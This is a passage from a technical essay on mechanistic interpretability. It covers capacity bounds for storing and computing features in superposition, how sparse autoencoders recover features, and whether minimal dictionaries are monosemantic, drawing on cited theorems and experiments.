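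Adding a bias and an activation function to the readout doesn't change the lower bound's growth rate. If ReLU(b·x + c) is positive exactly when a feature is on, then b·x is larger for every input with the feature than for any input without it, so a threshold on b·x can also detect the feature. Garg and colleagues prove that threshold readouts also need Ω((k²/log k) log(m/k)) neurons, provided k is less than √m. The encoder of a ReLU SAE computes ReLU(b·x + c) for each atom, so the bound also applies when each atom has to detect one feature.

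### A million features

For a million features with 50 active at once, the formulas give the following numbers if we set every hidden constant to one and use natural logarithms.

| Decoder | Formula | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Search | k ln(m/k) | about 500 |
| Weighted sums, necessary | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | about 6,300 |
| Weighted sums, sufficient | k² ln m | about 35,000 |

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make a similar comparison for 100 active features in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They get 920 neurons when the features are read out by search and 20,000 when they are read out by weighted sums, and note that a typical layer width of 4,096 lies between the two.

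The constants matter a great deal. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found experimentally that search starts to succeed at about twice the number of neurons given by its formula, which would be 990 neurons for 50 active features. The random-directions argument requires 553,000 neurons for weighted sums with an error below 0.5, more than half the number of features.

A more careful arrangement needs far fewer neurons. It places 10,201 neurons in a 101×101 grid and gives each feature a different curve y = ax² + bx + c, where all the numbers are whole and arithmetic wraps around at 101. This allows 101³ = 1,030,301 features. Each curve passes through one cell in every column, and two different curves share at most two cells because 101 is prime. A feature that is on adds 1 to every neuron on its curve, and its readout is the average activation along that curve. If at most 50 features are on, the readout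 is at least 1 for each of them and at most 50 × 2/101 ≈ 0.99 for any feature that is off.

10,201 neurons are enough to store a million on-or-off features when any 50 of them are on, although the margin is tiny. If the values can lie anywhere between −1 and 1 and the error must stay below 0.5, a 211×211 grid of 44,521 neurons is enough. The estimate of 35,000 is therefore reasonable for weighted sums, but only if the directions are well chosen.

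### Readouts that usually work

These guarantees cover the worst combination of features, in which all the interference pushes a readout the same way. With random directions, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. The total interference from k features is then typically about √(k/d), rather than k times a single overlap. Vompa uses this to show that, without noise,

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

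neurons are enough to read all m features with an error below ε, except with probability δ. For a million features with 50 active, an error limit of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 7,600 neurons. The grid needs 44,521 for every combination, so accepting occasional failures saves a factor of about six. The growth rates alone, k log m and k² log m, would suggest a factor of 50.

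Garg and colleagues show that a single set of directions works for every combination of active features. Vompa instead fixes one combination and then draws the directions at random, so δ is the probability that they fail for that combination. On average over the draws, at most 1% of combinations fail, but any particular draw may fail on some. There are about 10²³⁵ ways to choose 50 features from a million, and 1% of that is about 10²³³. The result also assumes that the feature values don't depend on the directions, which excludes inputs designed to exploit the interference. Vompa acknowledges that the directions in a trained network are not random.

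Ivanitskiy and colleagues avoid one of these limitations by fixing the directions first and then turning on each feature independently at random. If the overlaps between directions are small and evenly spread, a readout with a bias and a ReLU identifies all the active features with high probability, as long as their expected number is well below d/log m. The same kind of readout can handle only about √d active features if it must work for every combination of them.

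Even the typical capacity falls steeply as more features become active. With 768 neurons and the same tolerances as before, Vompa's formula guarantees room for about a million features when five are active, 44,000 when six are, and 800 when eight are. Unpacking the layer could therefore require one about 1,400 times as wide when five features are active, but barely wider when eight are. These figures are lower bounds, so a layer might hold more.

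The GPT-2 SAE goes far beyond them, with about 65 of 25,000 atoms active in a layer of 768 neurons. If its atoms were random directions with equal weights, a simple readout with a threshold of one half would typically select about 1,000 inactive atoms along with most of the active ones. Search would need about 774 neurons by the twofold rule, very close to the layer's 768. Real atoms and weights are far from random, and the SAE's encoder can use their patterns.

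Linear readouts can look much worse when judged by their average squared error. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, a bound that Shi and colleagues describe implies that linear readouts explain at most a fraction d/m of the total variance. This is one half for the earlier example of two features in one dimension, and less than 0.1% for a million features in 768 neurons. The bound is consistent with the guarantees above because a rare feature has very little variance. Interference of 0.1 whenever the feature is off can add more squared error than that variance, even if a threshold can still be used to distinguish on from off.

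By this measure, a nonlinear output helps a great deal. In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) study decoders that raise each readout to an odd power. Cubing, for example, leaves a value of 1 unchanged but shrinks interference of 0.1 to 0.001. They prove that if each feature is active with a probability p below about 1/d³, a network that cubes its readouts can remove squared error of order pd³. Linear readouts remove only order pd, the same as storing d features at right angles and ignoring the rest.

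### Finding the directions

All these decoders need the features' directions, or at least weights that suit them. In a trained network, researchers must learn these from data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested how much difference this makes, using artificial data with 50 to 10,000 features mixed at random into fewer dimensions. The task was to tell whether the first feature's value was above 0.5. During training, this feature appeared only with features from one half of the list. In the test, it appeared with features from the other half, so a method that relied on the features seen with it in training would fail.

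The search method was FISTA, which looks for a sparse code for each input separately by balancing the reconstruction error against the sum of the weights. One version was given the true directions, and another learned its own dictionary. The experiments compared both versions with several kinds of SAE and with a linear probe trained on labelled examples.

| Method | Accuracy on new combinations, up to 500 features | Correlation with the true features, 10,000 features |
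|---|---|---|
| Search with the true dictionary | about 97% | at least 0.83 |
| Search with a learned dictionary | 92% | about 0.3 |
| Linear probes | 83% | below 0.1 |

Since search with the true dictionary worked at every size, the activations contained enough information to recover the features. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over probes on the raw activations.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether the SAEs' dictionaries or their encoders were at fault by keeping each trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with search. This made no meaningful difference, so the dictionary was the main problem. Learning a dictionary by search didn't fix this at large sizes. With 5,000 features, the learned atoms had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 to the true directions, where 1 is a perfect match.

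More data helped search with a learned dictionary but not the SAEs. With 100 features, ten of them active, in 47 dimensions, about 1,000 training examples raised the correlation for search from 0.5 to 0.98. The SAEs didn't catch up however many examples they received. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports a similar problem on other artificial data with known features. In each run, at most 3.6% of the true features had their own atom with a cosine similarity above 0.95.

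In Vompa's experiments, the decoder seems to matter more. The experiments compared a standard TopK SAE with two that refine their codes over several steps, using 32 active atoms and a dictionary four times as wide as the layer. On CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, the share of variance explained rose from 70% to 76% with the best method, a greedy one called matching pursuit. On Qwen3-4B, an open language model from Alibaba, all the SAEs explained about 99.9% of the variance, but replacing the activations with their reconstructions increased the model's prediction loss by 0.100 with the standard SAE and 0.041 with matching pursuit. The other refinement method made the loss worse when it ran for 16 steps. Each SAE learned its own dictionary, so these gains may come from better atoms as well as better decoding, and they don't contradict the experiment that replaced only the encoder.

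The true features in real language models are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare methods only on tasks such as identifying the topic of a text. On eight such data sets, using activations from Gemma-2-2B and dictionaries of 16,384 atoms, average accuracy was 95.8% for search with a learned dictionary, 95.6% for probes on the raw activations and 94.6% for a TopK SAE. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, the three methods differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. No public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so these comparisons don't test the failure that appeared in the artificial data.

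## What would it cost to compute with one neuron per feature?

Storing a feature only preserves a value that an earlier layer computed, but a network must also compute new features from old ones, such as "a cat and a dog" from "a cat" and "a dog". This computation would be easy to follow if each new feature had its own neuron, but the layer might have to be much wider. When few features are active at once, a layer can store a number of features exponential in its width, so giving each one its own neuron can widen the layer exponentially. For some families of computations, the width grows at most roughly quadratically.

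### Many ANDs at once

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies networks that compute many logical ANDs in parallel. There are m inputs, each on (1) or off (0), with at most two on at once. For each of m′ specified pairs of inputs, the network must output 1 if both are on and 0 otherwise. One neuron per output is enough, because ReLU(x + y − 1) is 1 if x and y are both on and 0 otherwise. Adler and Shavit ask how few neurons are enough if the inputs and outputs are both in superposition, so that every layer has only n neurons.

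The lower bound comes from counting the possible tasks. Each task uses the same m′ different pairs but assigns them to the outputs in a different order. The network's architecture stays the same across tasks, and its parameters (the weights and biases) determine which order it computes.

1. Any two orders are different functions. Some pair goes to different outputs in the two orders, so turning on that pair's inputs puts the 1 in different places.
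2. Each order therefore needs its own parameter setting. There are m′! orders, and B bits allow only 2^B settings.
3. So B must be at least log₂(m′!), which is about m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′. This is Ω(m′ log m′) bits.

The argument holds however the network computes. It doesn't give a bound for any particular order, because a few orders may have short descriptions. But fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the bound.

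The weights between two layers of n neurons form a table with n² entries. If the number of bits per weight and the number of layers are fixed, the network holds at most a constant times n² bits, so n must be Ω(√(m′ log m′)). For 100 million ANDs, the count gives 2.5 billion bits. Storing them in a single table of weights takes about 50,000 neurons per layer at one bit per weight, or about 12,500 at 16 bits per weight.

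The bound changes little if the network is allowed some mistakes. Adler and Shavit test the network on m′ inputs, each of which turns on exactly one of the listed pairs, because a network that always outputs zeros could score well if tested on all possible pairs of inputs. Suppose the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of these tests, with ε below one half. They select a collection of orders in which any two disagree on more than a fraction 2ε of the tests. One parameter setting can't compute two such orders with an error rate of at most ε, so each order still needs its own setting. The collection has at least ((1 − 2ε)m′)! members, so the bound is still Ω(m′ log m′) bits. For 100 million ANDs and 10% errors, it falls from 2.5 billion bits to 2.0 billion.

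### Computing through channels

Adler and Shavit also construct a network that nearly matches the bound, with O(√m′ log m′) neurons and a fixed number of layers. Each AND has a channel, a small set of neurons that overlaps only slightly with the channels of other ANDs.

Nine neurons in a 3×3 grid are enough to illustrate this. If lines can wrap around the edges, the grid has 12 lines of three neurons: three rows, three columns and six diagonals. Any two lines share at most one neuron. Each line is the channel for one AND of two inputs, so there are 24 inputs in total. An input that is on adds 1 to every neuron in its channel. Each neuron then subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, and each output is the average over its channel.

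If both inputs of one AND are on, every neuron in its channel is at 1, so the channel's average is 1. Every other channel contains at most one of these neurons and averages at most 1/3. If the two active inputs belong to different ANDs, only a neuron in both channels can be above zero, so no channel's average exceeds 1/3. A threshold of 1/2 therefore gives all 12 answers from nine neurons.

In this example, the inputs arrive separately. The full construction also handles inputs in superposition:

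1. Each input has its own code, a small random set of neurons on which it writes a 1. The average over a code approximately recovers its input.
2. The network writes both inputs of each AND onto that AND's channel, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.
3. It averages over each channel, writes the result onto a new random code for that output, and rounds away the remaining noise.

Reading a code and writing to a channel are both linear operations, so one can multiply their matrices in advance. The product has only n × n entries, and the finished network has no wide layer in between with one number per feature. To interpret such a network feature by feature, someone would have to undo this multiplication.

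Channels work badly for an input that belongs to thousands of ANDs, because it partly activates thousands of channels. Adler and Shavit treat an input separately if it belongs to more than m′^(1/4) ANDs, which is 100 when m′ is 100 million. Two such inputs each keep their own code, and the network computes their AND on the neurons where the codes overlap. The final outputs are exact, so any number of these networks can be chained without accumulating errors.

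### A quadratic ceiling

The lower bound also implies that n neurons can compute at most O(n²/log n) features of this kind. Giving each feature its own neuron therefore widens the layer to O(n²/log n) neurons at most. Setting the unknown constants to one, we get these widths for 100 million ANDs:

| Network | Neurons per layer |
|---|---|
| One neuron per AND | 100 million |
| Adler and Shavit's construction | about 270,000 |
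| Lower bound, one bit per weight | about 50,000 |

By this rough estimate, the smallest network that shares neurons among ANDs has 50,000 to 270,000 neurons. A network with one neuron per AND is therefore about 400 to 2,000 times as wide.

As width grows, the upper limit on computation rises much more slowly than storage capacity. The next table bases its storage figures on the earlier guarantee with five active features, and its computation figures on a single matrix of 16-bit weights.

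| Neurons | Features the layer can store | ANDs it can compute |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | at least about 1 million | at most about 540,000 |
| 7,680 | at least about 10⁸¹ | at most about 40 million |

The extra neurons need not require many extra bits. In the network with one neuron per AND, each neuron has only two incoming connections. With 100,000 inputs, naming two of them takes about 33 bits, so 100 million ANDs take about 3.3 billion bits. That is close to the minimum of 2.5 billion for any network.

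The layers that store features can also stay narrow. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study how wide the layer that stores the inputs must be when each AND has its own neuron. They assume random feature directions and random inputs, and require every output to be correct with high probability. If k out of k⁴ features are active, recovering the features themselves takes about 18k ln k dimensions, and computing every pairwise AND directly takes about 50k ln k. For 50 active features out of 6.25 million, these formulas give about 3,500 and 9,800 dimensions. So even when the computing layer is very wide, the storage layer can be less than three times as wide as recovery alone requires.

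### All pairs, and random networks

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study a task with no choice of pairs, in which the network computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it is active when at least two of its inputs are on. To read the AND of a particular pair, one averages over the neurons that read both inputs. Õ(√m) neurons are enough for any fixed number of active inputs, even if the inputs are in superposition. (The tilde hides powers of log m.)

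With 14,143 inputs there are about 100 million pairs, and √m is 119. This does not contradict the lower bound of 50,000 neurons because, as Shi and colleagues point out, that bound is for a network that must be able to compute any task in a family, and here there is only one task. The width also excludes the readouts that pick out each pair.

The hidden factors can be enormous. If the inputs arrive separately, the width is O(log⁸ m/ε²) for an error of ε. For a million inputs and an error of 0.1, this formula gives about 2.5 trillion neurons, five times as many as a network with one neuron per AND would need.

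Hänni and colleagues also consider deep circuits in which each layer computes m chosen gates. Small errors would grow from layer to layer, so they insert error-correction layers, which raises the width to Õ(m^(2/3)) for a fixed number of active features. The network is then correct on all but a negligible fraction of sparse inputs. The width of Adler and Shavit's construction grows more slowly with m, but this makes little difference at 100 million gates per layer, where m^(2/3) is about 215,000 and their construction's figure is 270,000.

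Hänni and colleagues also prove that we can read every pairwise AND from a wide enough layer with random weights by taking a weighted sum of its activations. For any two inputs, we compare the average activation of the neurons whose weights on them have the same sign with that of the neurons whose weights have opposite signs. If only one input is on, both averages are about 0.40 for normally distributed weights with standard deviation one. If both are on, the averages are about 0.80 and 0.33. The difference between the averages is therefore proportional to the AND, plus noise that shrinks as the layer gets wider.

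So a successful linear probe for a combination of two features doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or that later layers use it. A description with one neuron for every readable feature could be far larger than a description of what the network does. Hänni and colleagues suggest similar caution about the features that SAEs find.

### What trained networks do

These constructions show which weights would work, but training might not find them. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons to detect whether any of eight ANDs was true. The trained network had channels: the two inputs of each AND had almost identical weights on the neurons that count as evidence for "true". One pair, for example, had positive weights on neurons 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. The channels overlapped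 even though there were enough neurons to give each AND two of its own. With enough training data, the researchers could nearly always reconstruct the whole formula by matching each input to the one with the most similar weights, ignoring signs.

This is good evidence for channels but weak evidence that they save neurons. In larger tests, where each AND had four inputs, Adler and colleagues used 16, 32 and 64 hidden neurons. In all three, training errors began to accumulate when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons.

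Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs, usually with three inputs on and 1,000 hidden neurons. The solution was dense, with every neuron contributing to every output. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs, this gives four types of neuron, with roughly these activations if we ignore the other inputs:

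| Weights on the two inputs | Both off | Only first on | Only second on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.25 and 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25 and −0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.25, which is the AND multiplied by 0.25. The signs match those in the readout for random networks, and Newgas found that a random first layer worked almost as well. The networks did not form separate circuits even when they had enough neurons for one per AND. Training included a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading each computation over many neurons.

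Another experiment's apparent saving was probably not real. A network from 2025 appeared to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs with 50 neurons, because its error was lower than that of a network that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to the architecture, which accidentally mixed the inputs into the values that the network had to produce. The advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. A network trained with the mixing also lost its advantage after further training without the mixing.

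Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixing and changed the training objective. With squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors more heavily, it handled all 100 about equally well. Ignoring half the inputs gave an error 28 times as large by this measure. Each input used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. When the researchers moved one input's activations onto another input's neurons, the network produced the second input's output in every case tested.

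This is the clearest example here of a trained network that computes more functions than it has neurons. However, Shi and colleagues report that its outputs are only approximate, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1. The result also depends on an unusual training objective, so it doesn't establish that language models compute this way.

### Where the bounds apply

The quadratic ceiling assumes each weight has a limited number of bits. With unlimited precision, a single weight could encode the entire list of pairs, and the counting argument would give no limit on the number of neurons.

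The ceiling also applies to an architecture that must be able to compute any task in the family. A trained network computes one function, which may have regularities that let a much smaller network compute it. Adler and Shavit suggest that a similar count could apply to language models if training on differently shuffled text produced sufficiently different functions, but they don't prove it. If the outputs can be in any order, the bound for networks that never err falls to Ω(m′ log(m(m − 1)/(2m′))) bits when the task includes at most half of all pairs. Only one task includes every pair, so specifying it takes no bits.

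The savings from sharing neurons depend on sparsity. The proof of the lower bound uses only inputs with two active features, so the bound also holds for networks that must handle more. But for v active features, Adler and Shavit's construction needs more neurons by a factor of O(v2^v log m). The v2^v part is about 10,000 for ten active features and about 2 × 10²¹ for 65, the number of atoms typically active in the GPT-2 SAE. With 65 active features, the construction therefore no longer proves that using one neuron per feature requires more neurons than sharing them.

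## Is the smallest dictionary also the most interpretable one?

Giving every feature its own neuron makes a layer easier to follow, but it can also make the layer far wider. We could instead look for the smallest description that fits the data, hoping that a description without redundancy must use the data's natural parts. This works in some cases but not others, depending largely on which combinations of concepts occur in the data.

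### One part for two unrelated objects

Suppose a table describes two objects, and every state of one can occur with every state of the other. Each column stacks a column for the first object on top of a column for the second. Joining the two objects' parts lists always gives a valid list for the pair. If P and Q are the polytopes for the two objects, the pair is their Cartesian product P × Q, whose extension complexity is at most the sum of theirs.

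Researchers asked at a 2013 seminar whether a shorter list could work, though it seems obvious that none could. Grande, Padrol and Sanyal (2016), in *Extension complexity and realization spaces of hypersimplices*, conjectured that the extension complexity of a product of two polytopes always equals the sum of their extension complexities, noting that "two out of three authors" believed it. They proved it when one of the polytopes is a simplex. Tiwary, Weltge and Zenklusen (2017), in *Extension complexities of Cartesian products involving a pyramid*, extended the proof to the case where one is a pyramid.

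Shitov disproved the conjecture in November 2026 with a proof generated by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro. The counterexample is a 59-dimensional polytope with extension complexity 92, while the product of two copies has extension complexity at most 183. About three weeks later, *Unbounded savings in the extension complexity of Cartesian products* (Liu, 2026) gave an independent counterexample in 24 dimensions, where the extension complexity is exactly 40 for one copy and exactly 79 for the product of two.

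A simplified version has six lamps in a ring, numbered 0 to 5. The parts list already contains the six pairs of neighbouring lamps, because other patterns need them. Three further patterns each light three lamps in a row. Each of these is a pair plus a single lamp, which can be the one at either end of the row.

| Pattern | One way | Another way |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 + (1, 2) | 2 + (0, 1) |
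| 2, 3, 4 | 2 + (3, 4) | 4 + (2, 3) |
| 4, 5, 0 | 4 + (5, 0) | 0 + (4, 5) |

One ring needs two extra parts. Lamps 0 and 2 are enough, since every pattern can use one of them. One extra part is not enough. The number of even-numbered lamps minus the number of odd-numbered lamps is 0 for every pair and 1 for every pattern, so no pattern consists of pairs alone. A single extra part would therefore have to fit inside all three patterns, but no lamp belongs to all of them.

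Two rings described separately therefore need four extra parts. Described together, they need only three, each of which lights the same lamp in both rings (lamp 0, 2 or 4). Each ring can use two of these three lamps, so there is always at least one that both can use. For example, if one ring shows 0, 1, 2 and the other shows 2, 3, 4, both can use lamp 2.

In Liu's table, two parts replace each pair of neighbouring lamps. One copy needs 12 + 2 = 14 parts, and two copies need 24 + 3 = 27. To force every factorization to contain close matches to the 12 fixed parts, Liu adds columns in which one fixed part is a million times as strong as the pattern. The table's rank and its rectangle-covering bound are both at most 12, so the proof that 14 parts are necessary has to use the sizes of the entries. Turning the table into a polytope adds exactly 26 parts per copy, so one copy then needs 40 parts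 and two copies need 79.

The saving can be as large as we like. Suppose there are 2j − 1 labels and each state of an object can use any label from some set of j. Any two such sets overlap, so two copies can share 2j − 1 parts, one fewer than the 2j they need separately. Liu combines many systems of this kind, with rapidly growing values of j, to build a polytope whose two copies save at least t parts, for any chosen t. For some pairs of different polytopes, the saving is at least a fixed fraction of the total, although the proved fraction is tiny and no pair can save more than half.

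Liu's paper does not discuss interpretability but seems to have a consequence for it. If every part described only one of the two copies, the parts for each copy would form a complete list for that copy, so there would be at least 80 in total. Every list of 79 parts therefore contains at least one that mixes the two copies, even though the copies are unrelated and occur in every combination. The shortest list here is not the cleanest, because separating the copies requires one extra part.

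If the two objects never appear together, they can't share a part, because a part that included both would be positive where the table has zeros. The number of parts needed for both is then exactly the sum of the numbers needed for each.

### When only one parts list fits

Even a parts list without mixtures is hard to trust if another list of the same length fits equally well. The two individual pixels are a valid parts list for the pictures (2, 1) and (1, 2), but so are the pictures themselves. *A Provably Correct and Robust Algorithm for Convolutive Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2019) notes that few results guarantee a unique factorization.

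David Donoho and Victoria Stodden gave widely cited conditions for uniqueness, with databases of images in mind. Imagine pictures of a figure whose left and right arms can each point up or down. The conditions are that:

- every picture shows exactly one position of each arm;
- each position of each arm lights some pixel that no other part lights, a property called separability;
- the data include every combination, which here means all four pictures.

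The ring of lamps is not separable, since every lamp belongs to at least two parts.

*A Characterization of the Non-Uniqueness of Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (2016) shows that some ambiguity can remain even when all three conditions hold. If the left shoulder is visible whether the left arm is up or down, its pixel is lit in every picture. A factorization can then assign that pixel to the right arm instead, or divide it between the arms. The parts are unique only if no pixel is lit in every position of a part.

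Separability also makes the parts easier to find. Donoho and Stodden gave no algorithm, but *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives one that runs in polynomial time on separable data. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2020) uses a version of the condition with rows and columns exchanged, where every part must appear alone in some column of the data. The solution is then unique if the parts are linearly independent.

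### Why a sparse code merges concepts

In an SAE, the limit on active atoms gives a much more common reason to mix concepts. Mencattini and colleagues study it in a model where the true concepts are known. Each concept is either on or off and has a direction of length one, all the directions are perpendicular, and the activation vector is the sum of the directions that are on. They measure three properties of an SAE:

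- The rate R is the average number of active atoms.
- The distortion D is the average squared length of the reconstruction error.
- The polysemanticity P is the average, over all atoms, of one minus the atom's largest squared cosine similarity to any concept. An atom that points along one concept scores 0, and an equal mixture of two scores 1/2.

Suppose that every atom stands for one concept and is active only when that concept is present. Each concept in the input then either has an active atom, which adds 1 to the rate, or is missing from the reconstruction, which adds 1 to the squared error. Averaging over inputs gives

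D + R = the average number of concepts present.

A monosemantic SAE can therefore reduce its error only by activating more atoms, while a polysemantic SAE can reach a lower error with the same number of active atoms because one atom can represent two concepts at once.

For example, suppose 30% of the texts in a collection mention both thunder and lightning, 5% mention only thunder, 5% mention only lightning, and the rest mention neither. The average number of concepts per text is 0.70.

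| Atoms in the dictionary | Most atoms active at once | Distortion D | Rate R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunder, lightning | 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Thunder, lightning | 2 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Thunder-and-lightning, thunder | 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Thunder-and-lightning, thunder, lightning | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |

With two atoms and one active at a time, replacing the lightning atom with a joint atom cuts the distortion from 0.30 to 0.05 and also lowers the rate. By the formula above, a monosemantic SAE with a distortion of at most 0.05 needs a rate of at least 0.65, nearly twice that of the dictionary with the joint atom. The last row shows that a joint atom still has an advantage in a larger dictionary. The smallest dictionary with no error is monosemantic, but it has the highest rate in the table. Either kind of dictionary can therefore be the smallest, depending on whether we count all the atoms or only the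 active ones.

The joint atom gives a lower error than the lightning atom whenever lightning occurs with thunder more often than without it. Mencattini and colleagues derive similar rules for three concepts and two atoms. They point out that the result depends on how often concepts occur together, rather than how strongly they are correlated. If thunder and lightning each appeared independently in 80% of texts, their correlation would be zero. But 64% of texts would mention both and only 16% would mention lightning alone, so the joint atom would still give the lower error. If each appeared in 3% of texts and both in 1%, they would occur together eleven times as often as expected by chance, but the lightning atom would give the lower error.

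Mencattini and colleagues also prove that, for any data and any class of SAEs, a stricter limit on polysemanticity never lowers the smallest possible rate at a given distortion, but it can leave that rate unchanged. To prove that the rate rises, they have to assume that no monosemantic SAE within the rate limit matches the best polysemantic one.

One experiment trained SAEs on artificial data with 20 concepts in six dimensions, where about 0.6 concepts were active on average. It varied the number of active atoms from one to eight and added a penalty for polysemanticity. As the theory predicts, lower polysemanticity came with larger errors or more active atoms. Twenty directions can't all be perpendicular in six dimensions, so the tradeoff also appears when the theorem's assumptions don't hold.

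### Testing measures of interpretability

The true concepts in a language model are unknown, so researchers can't calculate P directly and use substitute measures instead. Mencattini and colleagues propose a consistency test for these measures. They argue that if one SAE has both a lower rate and a lower distortion than another, a good measure should rate it as more polysemantic. They tested nine measures from SAEBench, a public benchmark, on published SAEs for Google's Gemma. For each of four measures, the table gives the share of pairs ranked the other way round. Random guessing would give 50%.

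| Measure | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations judged by a language model | 89% | 99% |
| Absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |

The measure that takes the most compute, which relies on a language model, did worst. It may still be correct, because the theorem compares the best possible SAEs at each rate and distortion, and trained SAEs fall short of that. A poorly trained SAE can have more active atoms, larger errors and more mixed concepts than a well trained one, and a correct measure would then fail the test on that pair.

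### A dictionary that cannot shrink

Peng and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the smallest sparse dictionary is the one made of the true atoms. They assume that a dictionary of M atoms rebuilds every activation vector exactly, with nonnegative weights and at most K atoms active. The atoms must be far enough from linear dependence that each vector has only one K-sparse code. The inputs must also be varied enough that, for every set of K atoms, the combinations of weights that occur don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces.

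Peng and colleagues prove that any other exact dictionary with unique codes must allow at least K active atoms. If it has the same size and limit, it is the same dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than M atoms, it needs at least 2K of them on some input.

The proof compares the original dictionary with a rival that never uses more than K′ atoms.

1. Take any K original atoms. The rival has only finitely many sets of K′ atoms, so by richness a single one of these sets must span everything that the K original atoms span. This already shows that K′ is at least K.
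2. Each original atom is therefore a combination of rival atoms. Link it to the ones it uses.
3. Any group of up to 2K original atoms has links to at least as many rival atoms, because the original atoms are linearly independent. If K′ is less than 2K, any K original atoms together have links to fewer than 2K rival atoms, because they all lie within the span of one set from step 1.
4. A new combinatorial lemma shows that, under these two conditions, we can pair every original atom with a different rival atom. The rival then has at least M atoms, so it isn't smaller.

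For almost every choice of M directions in d dimensions, removing a larger share of the atoms is even more expensive. A rival with M′ atoms needs at least 1 + (d − 1)(M − M′)/M of them on some input. With 768 neurons and K = 32, the two theorems together give these limits for rivals that still have more than 768 atoms:

| Atoms removed | Active atoms needed on some input |
|---|---|
| One | at least 64 |
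| 10% | at least 78 |
| 25% | at least 193 |
| 40% | at least 308 |
| 50% or more | no such dictionary exists |

### Rich combinations and frequent ones

In the thunder and lightning example, the three-atom dictionary is exact with one active atom at a time, while the monosemantic dictionary needs two active atoms for texts that mention both concepts. One atom would not be enough if the data were rich, but here each concept is only on or off, so all texts that mention both have the same activation vector, which a single atom can reconstruct.

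Suppose instead that each concept's strength varies, so a text can be mostly about thunder and mention lightning only briefly. The vectors for texts with both concepts then fill a two-dimensional area, and no finite list of atoms can rebuild them all exactly using one atom per text. If the two strengths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the joint atom leaves an average squared error of 1/12 on these texts.

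But an average error of 1/12 is lower than the 1/6 from using only the atom for the stronger concept. The uniqueness theorem requires exact reconstruction of every input, however rare its combination of concepts, whereas SAE training minimizes an average over inputs, so common combinations count for more. Richness requires only that varied combinations occur, while the tradeoff found by Mencattini and colleagues depends on how often they occur.

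Peng and colleagues address frequency in another theorem, about dictionaries with m atoms, where m is less than M. Suppose the average error of such a dictionary is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. The dictionary then contains a close match to every true atom that occurs often enough compared with the total frequency of all the atoms beyond the m most common. They assume that exactly K atoms are active on each input, that strengths vary freely, and that for any two atoms, each occurs without the other at least a fixed share of the time. The last assumption is needed because two atoms that always occurred together could not be separated. The example would meet it, since thunder occurs without lightning in one seventh of its texts.

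The theorem therefore allows a small dictionary to merge thunder and lightning and a larger one to separate them. But its guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to i^(−1.5), the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows like the cube root of the dictionary size m, which is about 50 for a dictionary of 131,072, ignoring the constant factor. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share.

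### Do the same atoms appear in different dictionaries?

If true atoms exist, a larger SAE should keep the common atoms that a smaller one finds, and SAEs trained on different data should share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested this on Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, two embedding models that turn a text into a single vector. They used about 90 million texts to train SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms, and counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

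In the SAEs with 4,096 atoms, 73% of the atoms for the Google model and 69% for the Nvidia model had a match in every larger SAE. When Peng and colleagues matched atoms by how strongly they were active on the same texts, rather than by direction, the shares were 60% and 66%. They also trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. For the directions found by PCA, the share was mostly zero and never above 15%.

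This is good evidence that SAEs find some structure that doesn't depend on their size or the exact data, but weaker evidence that the shared atoms are pure. An equal mixture of two perpendicular atoms has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, just enough to count as a match. A joint atom for thunder and lightning in a small SAE could therefore match a thunder atom in every larger one. The experiments also use only the final vectors of embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next.

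### Features that split and return

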